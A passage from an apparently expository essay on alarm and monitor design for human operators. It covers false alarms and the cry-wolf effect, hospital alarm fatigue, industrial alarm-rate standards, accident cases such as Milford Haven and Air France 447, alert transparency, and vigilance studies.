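By the same multiplication, if mistrust has led the operator to ignore half of all alerts without looking, the monitor and operator together detect at most 47.5% of hazards. The monitor in the bottom row of the table detects only 54% by itself, but with an operator who acts on 90% of its true alerts, the pair would detect 49%, with less than one hundredth as many false alarms. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to a given share of false alarms, which only experiments can establish.

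### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system, *compliance* (acting when the alarm sounds) and *reliance* (taking no precautions while it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. For example, an operator whose monitor raises many false alarms but never misses a hazard can safely ignore the instruments until the alarm sounds.

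Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each, the gauge left its permitted range in half, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group of eight worked without help. The other three groups had an aid that spoke a warning:

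- The perfect aid detected all 40 failures and raised no false alarms.
- The false-alarm-prone aid also detected all 40 failures, but raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The miss-prone aid raised no false alarms, but detected only 8 of the 40 failures.

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which type of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
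|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of student and aid together (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures (s) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a correct alert (s) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

False alarms hurt performance more. Students with the aid prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They still acted on 93% of correct alerts, but took about 1.3 seconds longer than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. A drone operator with 4 seconds to respond could not easily spare that time.

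Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also trusted its silence less, although it was silent only when nothing was wrong. Their joystick errors before any alert averaged 243 units, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none, so they seem to have been watching the gauge when they didn't need to. The miss-prone aid reduced reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss and so damages trust in the whole system. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the false-alarm-prone aid interrupted the students more often.

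The result depends on the students' ability to catch failures the aid missed, which many operators, such as an on-call assistant, can't do. The gauge was always on screen, and each failure lasted until the student reported it or the trial ended. Students wrongly accepted the aid's silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. The experiment gives continuous supervisors reason to worry more about false alarms than misses, but it doesn't justify raising a monitor's alert threshold when nobody checks for failures it misses.

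### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies to find out how reliable an aid must be to help at all. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's verdicts that are right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The researchers scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

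Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more controllers. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance and dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided baseline, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The crossover moved only to 65%, but the confidence interval widened to 39–72%.

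Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse in any comparison, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, there would have been no crossover to calculate, so the 70% figure is much less secure than its frequent use as a rule of thumb suggests. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between an aid's positive predictive value and its benefit, although large differences between the studies' tasks could easily have hidden one.

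Reliability is an even worse measure when hazards are rare, because it counts every correct silence. The monitor in the example is right in 99% of minutes, far above any proposed threshold, yet 99% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right in 99.99% of minutes. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict software passed the 65% threshold when they counted every correct silence about aircraft that were not in conflict, and failed when they counted none. A buyer should ask for the hit rate, the number of false alarms per shift and the positive predictive value at a realistic hazard rate, and should give little weight to a single percentage.

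### When people stop answering

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews two experiments from 1995 that measured it. In one, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were right, but slowly when only 25% were. In the other, most people answered roughly the same share of alarms as they believed to be right, which is called *probability matching*.

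Probability matching is a poor strategy if the operator can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 80% of alarms are true and the operator answers a random 80% of all alarms, the decision is correct in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Answering every alarm would be correct in 80% of cases. When a miss is much worse than a wasted response, the operator should answer every alarm even if few are true.

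Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who controlled the quality of a simulated chemical product while doing other work. The share of correct alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, most participants left a significant number unanswered. Only 8% of participants answered nearly every alarm when 50% of alarms were correct, compared with 90% of participants when 90% of alarms were correct.

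In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, though this took time from their other work. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. Making the check more laborious in the third experiment did not change that result, but adding another task in the fourth did affect it. The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate therefore depends on how easily the operator can check an alert and on what else there is to do. If each check takes a minute, 4.8 false alarms a shift from one machine take about five minutes, which hardly matters, but an operator with fifty such machines could spend much of the shift checking alarms.

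Even the worst alarms in these experiments were right ten times as often as those in the example, so the experiments cannot show how people respond when more than 99% of alerts are false. People also make poor use of good aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and gave an estimate of its certainty with each verdict. Together, person and aid performed about as well as the least efficient model the paper considered, and people combined their judgement with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

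### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals provide the largest body of field evidence. Their staff use the term *alarm fatigue* for the problem, which arises from patient monitors that sound whenever a heart rate, an oxygen level or another measurement crosses a limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. They also examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

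A false alarm reports something that has not happened, but many accurate alarms also require no action, such as those for a brief dip in oxygen. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) counted both types using video recordings from a children's hospital, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. In intensive care, 87% of alarms about patients' vital signs needed no action, as did 99% on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to many such alarms in the previous two hours than when they had been exposed to few. This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but nurses with many alarms may also have been busier, and the recordings can't fully separate the two causes.

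Hospitals can remove many of these alarms by changing settings. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial on one unit at Boston Medical Center, which widened its default heart-rate limits and made the remaining heart-rate alarms require a nurse's attention. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and staff reported no harm from a missed event. A short trial on one unit could easily fail to detect a rare harm, so the good evidence that the change reduced noise is stronger than the evidence that it was safe. The result does suggest that the old limits produced many alarms of little use, and developers of robots or drones can check their own alarm settings for the same problem before trying to improve the detector. Industrial standards go further and limit the number of alarms per operator.

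### Alerts that show how likely a hazard is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it sounds the same for a reading just above the threshold as for one far above it. A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, such as yellow for "possible" and red for "probable". This gives the operator more of the monitor's information without making the monitor more sensitive.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones while participants also did another task. Participants trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more and did better at both tasks. When they could check alerts against the raw data, they handled the alerts better with both kinds of alarm. Checking made them worse at the other task with ordinary alarms but not with likelihood alarms, presumably because participants with likelihood alarms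 knew which alerts to check.

Other results are less favourable. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested traffic alerts in a simulated cockpit and found no advantage for likelihood alarms. Later, in Berlin, 60 students each worked with one of four alarm systems of equal sensitivity (d′ = 1.7) and could not check the alarms. An ordinary alarm with a low threshold was right 43% of the time. Two likelihood alarms divided the same alerts into two or three levels. The fourth system, an ordinary alarm with a high threshold, was right 69% of the time.

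Compared with the low threshold, only the three-level alerts and the high threshold improved the students' ability to tell faults from false alarms. The high threshold also led to the fewest missed faults overall, even though the alarm itself missed about 26% of faults at that setting and about 3% at the low threshold, as calculated from the published settings. The students must have ignored so many low-threshold alarms that they lost the benefit of its lower miss rate, much as in the multiplication of hit rates above.

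The payment scheme probably contributed, because students lost the same two points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault, so it was sensible to ignore an alarm that was right 43% of the time. An operator who believes that a missed alarm could kill someone would probably respond to more alarms. Faults also occurred in 30% of cases, far more often than in a working drone fleet. If a hazard is present in one minute out of 10,000, even "probable" alerts may be wrong most of the time, so a designer should calculate that level's predictive value before labeling it "probable".

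### Can an unnecessary alert be useful?

Some alerts that count as false are still useful. Two aircraft that pass just outside the limit of 5 nautical miles are not in conflict, but a controller would probably want to watch them. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* lets an event be partly a signal, with a value between 0 and 1, instead of classing it as either "hazard" or "no hazard". Rein and colleagues describe an analysis of the conflict software that used this approach, so an alert about aircraft just outside the limit was not simply an error. A driver may also accept a warning about a car ahead that brakes and then turns off the road, because the reason for the warning is visible, whereas a driver who sees no cause for an alert learns only that the system makes mistakes.

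False alarms are a poor way to keep operators practised, which is the second argument for unnecessary alerts. Operators may need the practice, because one whose monitor has the high threshold from the table would get about one alert a month from each machine and might have forgotten the procedure by the time it came. People are also bad at noticing rare signals. But the students with the false-alarm-prone aid heard 72 alerts, nine times as many as those with the miss-prone aid, and were much slower to respond to the correct ones. False alarms let operators practise noticing and checking alerts, but almost never ordering a landing.

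Deliberate drills would give better practice. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, then display a message that the weapon was a test. A drone company could do the same with recorded hazards, provided that the interface intercepts the operator's landing command before it reaches a real drone. Adding one drill per shift to the 4.8 false alarms in the example would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response from 0.9% to about 18%. The company would also learn how often its operators respond correctly, which it can't learn from real hazards that come only once in several weeks.

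## How should an alert be shown to the operator?

If operators respond badly in drills, the alert itself may be the cause. It may have appeared among forty others, or without any indication of what to do. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, and their rules are a good starting point for drones and cars.

### Every alarm needs a response

Every alarm needs a defined response and must come early enough for the operator to carry it out before conditions get worse, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator. IChemE (2021), the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that normal events such as "pump stopped" should not appear as alarms.

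Monitors of learned components can easily break this rule. "Anomaly score 0.83" has no defined response, but "Camera unreliable in fog: land or turn back" does. To write the second message, the designer has to decide what an operator should do in fog, and sometimes this shows that the alarm is unnecessary. If the answer is always to slow down, the drone can slow down by itself. A checklist from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, includes a question about alarms that prompt an action engineers should have automated. If nobody needs to do anything, the score belongs in a log for the engineers.

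### Priorities and suppression

When several alarms are active, the operator needs to know which to deal with first. Designers usually set an alarm's priority by how bad the consequences would be and how little time is left to respond. For a drone, a failing rotor would be high priority, and a battery that will need charging after the next delivery would be low. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more than 5% are high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly.

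One fault can also set off many alarms. When a drone's rotor fails, the drone may vibrate, lose height, leave its path and use too much power, and each of these problems may have its own alarm. The operator needs only the rotor alarm, so the software can hide the other four. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post for engineers, lists related techniques, such as showing the first alarm of a group, hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm is active, and silencing alarms from equipment that is out of service. Operators can also *shelve* a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

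Suppressing later alarms relies on an assumption about what caused them. If a separate navigation fault takes the drone off its path at the same time as the rotor failure, the software hides an alarm that the operator needs. It is safer to collapse the later alarms under the first one, where the operator can still open them, and to show them again if they persist after the first fault clears.

### Alarm rates and floods

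Three documents set limits on how many alarms one person should receive. They are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, ISA-18.2, an American standard, and IEC 62682, an international one. The IChemE Safety Centre combines their figures:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes for each operator console | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
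| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours | under 5 (IEC and ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An *alarm flood* begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. The guidance dates from 2021. Since then, IEC (2022) has published a new version of its standard and EEMUA (2024) has published the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, so a company should check these figures against the new editions before adopting them.

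The target of one alarm per ten minutes comes from the time an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement return to normal. The figures are for large plants with central control rooms, and the guidance advises other industries to adjust them. A drone company could start from how long its own operators take to handle an alert. If each alert takes two minutes, five alerts in ten minutes would occupy the operator completely. At the rate of 4.8 false alarms per shift in the earlier example, ten machines would already produce one false alarm every ten minutes.

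The average rate doesn't show how alarms cluster. If alarms arrive independently at an average of one per ten minutes, there is a 63% chance that another will arrive during the ten minutes an operator spends on the previous one. After a fault, alarms are not independent, so the standards also limit the peak rate. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators may be able to respond to ten alarms in ten minutes, but only for a short time and only if the alarms are simple.

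Honeywell (2005) surveyed 37 consoles. About a third achieved the recommended alarm rate in normal operation, but only 2 came close to the limit of 10 alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset. These results are two decades old, but they show that a console being quiet in normal operation is weak evidence that it will be quiet in an emergency.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how dangerous a flood of alarms can be. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid built up for hours until it overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, and one of them broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

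HSE's 1997 investigation report found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which a flood begins. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case, lists the excessive number of alarms as one reason the operators responded less effectively. It also lists control screens that gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving, which no single alarm could show.

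The alarms were one of several causes. HSE also criticises poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed properly, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of finding the closed valve, but would not have prevented it from closing.

### Sound, position and stages

An operator who is looking elsewhere can still hear a sound, but a sound gives little detail. Speech gives more, but a ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to speak, which is all the time available in the foggy drone example. For urgent hazards, a short sound with a few words on the screen is usually better.

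An alarm's sound should match its priority. *Improving Auditory Warning Design* (Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis, 1991) found that people judge warnings as more urgent when they are faster and higher in pitch. If a low battery produces a faster, higher sound than a failing rotor, the operator may well attend to the battery first.

An alert shown on the camera picture needs fewer words than a line in an alarm list. An outline around the unmarked tree, for example, shows the operator where to look, so the alert does not have to describe the place. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, another forum post, recommends placing alarms within the operator's field of view, using colours and flash rates consistently, and stating the condition, the equipment affected and the action required.

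An alert can also become stronger in stages. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, designed such alerts for biologists who film zebras and giraffes from drones. If a drone comes too close, the animals raise their heads, and then the herd may run. Software classifies the posture of each animal and calculates the share with raised heads. The operator sets a limit on this share, about 0.5 for herds that are used to people and 0.2 for herds that are not. The alerts have three stages:

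1. As the share approaches the limit, the indicator turns yellow without a sound.
2. When the share exceeds the limit, the indicator turns red and a single chime sounds.
3. If the share stays above the limit for more than ten seconds, a prompt flashes.

A false alert at the first stage barely burdens the operator, and the third stage gives an operator who missed the chime another chance to notice the alert. Staging the alert this way suits a hazard that develops slowly. The animals ran in four of seven recorded missions, and in those four the share had exceeded the limit between 22 and 91 seconds before they ran. For the drone in fog, the ten-second wait before the third stage would be far too long.

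Kline and colleagues ran the test without an operator, replaying the recordings and assuming a five-second intervention whenever the share exceeded the limit. On that assumption, the disturbance per mission fell from 14 seconds under manual piloting to 1 second. But the researchers acknowledge that recordings can't show whether backing away would have calmed the animals. They also report no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the chime would have sounded when the herd was not going to run.

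Even a silent highlight takes attention away from the rest of the screen. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a program to decide when a highlight is worth this cost. Their interface displays 4 delivery drones with 8 icons each, for things like battery level, wind and rotors. At every step of a simulation, the program chooses which icons to highlight, and receives this score:

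score = −[sum over all icons of weight × |actual value − value the user believes|] − 500 × (number of highlights)

A working rotor has the value 1, a failed one has the value 0, and the weight for rotors is 100. The penalty for a rotor failure that the user hasn't noticed is therefore 100 points per step. The penalty for showing a highlight for one step is 500 points, so the highlight is worthwhile only if it makes the user notice the failure more than five steps sooner.

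In one simulated scene, a drone met dangerous wind just as a failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind icon and then at the rotor. The program then removed the rotor's highlight and left the wind icon plain. A fixed rule that highlights every critical value for five seconds would have kept drawing attention to wind the user already knew about.

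The users, however, were all simulated. A model trained to predict eye movements determined where they looked, and a user who looked at a value once was assumed to know it. Real people can look at an icon without taking in what it shows, and the program would then remove the highlight too soon. Klößner and colleagues also saw cases where the program failed to highlight something critical, but they don't report how often. A simple fixed rule is at least predictable, so I would not replace one with a learned program until tests with real operators show a benefit.

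### How much an alert should explain

An operator who has noticed an alert must decide what to do about it. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out what information might help in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Their model has three levels, based on an earlier theory by Mica Endsley that people first perceive a situation, then understand it, and then predict what will happen next. Applied to the drone in fog, the levels would look like this:

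| Level | What the display gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the machine's state, goals and plan | "Flying to the delivery point at 15 m/s" |
| 2 | the reasons and constraints behind the plan | "Staying low because of the height limit; fog is making the camera unreliable" |
| 3 | the expected outcome and its uncertainty | "May miss obstacles; must brake within 4 seconds to be safe" |

Several experiments support adding the higher levels. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked people to choose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, with advice from software that was sometimes wrong. When the display included reasons and predictions, people were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and their response times and workload did not increase. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024)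 reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found promising effects on awareness and performance, generally without added workload.

More detail can also make decisions worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. Participants who saw the software's reasons were less likely to accept wrong suggestions. This benefit disappeared when the display also showed how old the underlying information was, which participants had to interpret for themselves.

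In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The participants were judging reviews and answering exam questions, not controlling a machine, but an operator could easily accept a false alarm that comes with a neat explanation.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference. Most of the tasks were unlike responding to an alert, and the experiments differed in many other ways, so the averages could hide a benefit in some settings. The favourable experiments mostly tested displays built for one specific control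 task. Overall, the evidence supports showing a reason that the operator can check quickly, such as the foggy picture itself, but gives little support to general explanations of how the software reached its verdict.

*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* describes AURA, a system that lets the operator question the explanation for an alert. AURA compares the robot with a simulation that receives the same commands. When the two diverge, a language model presents the most probable cause it has found and the evidence for it. The operator can then add information, challenge the reasoning or ask for other causes. The first alert about a compass error might give only the observed heading of 35 degrees and the expected heading of 2 degrees. After an operator confirms that magnetic interference was the cause, the next such alert also names that cause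 and mentions large metal structures nearby as a possible source.

To test AURA, the researchers pushed or blocked a robot in a water tank to imitate faults. With five confirmed cases in its memory, AURA needed an average of 1.8 turns of dialogue to reach a diagnosis, compared with 6.2 without them. Unlike the wildlife alerts and the learned highlights, this system was used by people, but a single expert scored its descriptions, and it has not yet been tested with operators from outside the research team. Each dialogue ended when the operator was more than 90% confident. Shorter dialogues are an improvement only if the diagnoses are right, and the researchers leave a rigorous test of diagnostic accuracy to future work. An operator who is shown the cause of an earlier fault first may confirm it too quickly when the new fault merely looks similar.

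### An alert that made people wait

Operators may also use an alert in a way its designers did not expect. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, describe an experiment at Coventry University in which 24 participants watched recorded drives from 3, 5, 7 or 9 automated vehicles on one large screen. If a vehicle was stuck, they had to call another operator, who would in theory take over. Each vehicle's window contained four things:

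- the view from the vehicle's front camera
- a message with the reason for a stop, such as "Stopped In Congestion", and, if needed, a request for help
- a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary
- a coloured border, which could turn amber after ten seconds without movement

The amber border was meant to help participants find stuck vehicles. To test this, the researchers left it out of one vehicle's final stop in each trial. Participants called for help more often without the border, both when the stop was designed to need help (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. In signal detection terms, the border seems to have raised people's threshold for calling for help without clearly improving their ability to tell the two kinds of stop apart.

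Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a preference for acting over waiting. In their account, an unexplained stop makes people uneasy, and the amber border reassures them that the vehicle has registered the stop. The instructions suggest a simpler explanation, because they defined amber as "stopped, but probably temporarily" and green as "not stationary". Without the alert, the border presumably stayed green while the timer counted up to nearly a minute. A participant who saw this could reasonably conclude that something was broken and call for help. In addition, the missing alerts always came at the end of a trial, when people may have behaved differently anyway.

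The other parts of the display had clearer effects. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83). Passenger stops, which lasted 45 seconds on average, led to 54% of the unnecessary interventions. The display did not show whether anyone had got in or out. Some participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle or further messages, which would address the cause of their doubt better than a colour.

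The message had the strongest effect. Participants called for help 92% of the time when the vehicle asked for it, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not ask. This is good when the message is right, but people who nearly always follow it add little protection when the vehicle misjudges its own situation.

### The wording of questions

In Austin, a vehicle sent its remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" This combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the other vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one with its signals off. An agent who can't see the signals has no correct answer to give.

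Some invented numbers show what a yes/no prompt loses. Suppose that half of the buses in question have active signals. In 90% of cases the picture is clear and the agent answers correctly 99% of the time. In the other 10% the picture is too poor, and the agent guesses and is right half the time. The overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

so about 6% of "No" answers are wrong. If the agent can answer "unsure" whenever the picture is poor, only 1% of "No" answers are wrong. In the remaining 10% of cases the car waits and sends a new picture.

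Information theory gives the same comparison in *bits*, where one bit is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. For an error rate e, the uncertainty that remains after the answer is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The forced answer provides 1 − H(0.059) = 0.68 bits on average. Allowing "unsure" raises this to 0.9 × (1 − H(0.01)) = 0.83 bits, although the agent has seen the same pictures. The forced answer loses information because it makes a guess look the same as an observation.

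A better prompt would contain two questions about the evidence, "Are red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?", each with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". It would show an enlarged clip several seconds long, because a flashing lamp is dark part of the time and could look switched off in a single still. The agent could also mark the stop arm on the picture, and the car could compare the mark with its own images. The agent would need a few more seconds to respond, which is acceptable while the car is stationary.

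The prompt should probably not show the car's guess before the agent answers, since the agent's answer is most useful when it is independent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. A company that chooses its interface by asking agents which one they prefer may therefore choose the wrong one.

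### When the monitor is blind

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

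The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, published in 2012, explains the logic of the warning. In simplified form, the warning sounded if

(angle of attack > limit) and (angle reading is valid)

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wings meet the air. The system treated the angle readings as invalid if all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. In the stall, air reached the speed probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid again, and the warning came back.

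The stall warning was therefore silent when the pilots held the nose up and sounded when they lowered it. The BEA could not establish what they made of this, and neither of them had mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds. It listed possible reasons why they did not recognise the stall, including brief earlier warnings that could have seemed spurious and the lack of any visual sign to confirm the sound. It recommended a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low.

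The rule had a sensible purpose. On the ground, there is too little airflow for the angle sensors to work, and without such a rule the warning could sound while the aircraft was taxiing. But it gave silence two meanings:

| Angle reading | Stall warning | What the pilot needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| valid, below the limit | silent | the aircraft is not stalled |
| valid, above the limit | sounds | the aircraft is stalled |
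| invalid | silent | the system can't detect a stall |

An interface needs a separate signal for the third row. In flight, the system could also keep the last valid verdict active until a new valid reading shows that the stall is over.

A newer design recommended by Bogg and Birrell confirms when a vehicle is performing as expected and gives no message when it is unsure. This might well lead people to intervene more often in the right cases, but the operator could not tell an unsure vehicle from one with a broken data link. A message such as "cannot tell whether I can continue" would let the operator distinguish the two.

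The wildlife system has a similar problem. According to the paper's text, the software leaves out any animal whose posture it can't classify with confidence, and notifies the operator if it has left out all of them. The pseudocode in the appendix instead includes those animals in the total but never counts them as having raised heads. Suppose 4 of 10 zebras have raised their heads and the limit is 0.3. In good light the share is 0.4, and the indicator turns red. If the light fades until the software can't classify any posture, the pseudocode gives a share of 0, and the indicator turns green.

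Telling operators that a check isn't working must not create another flood of alerts. A drone's camera may be unreliable many times a day, and a chime each time would soon be a nuisance. A permanent indicator can show which checks are working and how old the last valid reading is, and an alarm should sound only when the operator has something to do, such as ordering the drone to land. The indicator can't depend on the monitor to report its own failure, because a crashed program sends nothing. The monitor should send a signal at regular intervals, say every second, and the interface should replace "safe" with "not monitored" as soon as a signal fails to arrive.

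## How well do people watch automation that rarely fails?

A "not monitored" indicator is useful only if the operator looks at it. After months of safe flights, an operator has little reason to look and little recent practice at taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analysed both problems in 1983, mainly for chemical plants and aircraft, and researchers who study automated cars still cite her paper.

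### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. A takeover is usually needed because something has gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions, which require more skill than a normal day does.

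The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

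Plants have made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators busy but teach them to distrust it. Bainbridge prefers a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where manual control is impossible. If a failure develops within seconds, she wants an automatic response. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

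Most of this is argument, supported by few measurements. The process-control studies she cites, for example, compare beginners with experts but do not follow experts as their skills fade. The half-hour limit is easier to check, because psychologists have tested it in experiments since the 1940s.

### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth, a British scientist, wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he describes a clock with a single hand that jumped one step every second and occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched it for two hours and were asked to report the double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. This fall in detection is called the *vigilance decrement*.

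McWilliams and Ward (2021) report in *Underload on the Road* that later studies found performance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. Bainbridge's word "impossible" is therefore too strong. Mackworth's volunteers still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end, although that would be a poor result if each miss could kill someone.

There are two rival explanations. According to *underload* theories, people become less alert and their thoughts drift because too little happens. According to *overload* theories, constant watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which would explain why people find these tasks stressful. The theories lead to opposite advice about giving operators an extra task, which should help if they are underloaded but make them perform worse if they are overloaded.

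Signal detection theory offers a way to tell overload from underload. Researchers usually take a loss of sensitivity as a sign of overload, because a person short of attention can't separate signals from everything else. They take a higher threshold for responding as a sign of underload, because a person who has disengaged responds less to everything.

### Experiments with drivers

Greenlee and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement also appears in cars. Volunteers watched for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Their detection rate fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they described the job as demanding and stressful. According to McWilliams and Ward, the study had 22 participants and 15 critical events in the drive, enough to show a decline but not to measure its size precisely.

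In a larger experiment, reported in *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 students a 45-minute video of an automated drive. A car passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. The students had five seconds to press a key each time a car crossed.

| Quarter of the drive | Hazards detected | Mean response time (s) | False alarms |
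|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 1.03 | 2.7% |
| Second | 96.6% | 1.05 | 2.7% |
| Third | 93.4% | 1.12 | 3.5% |
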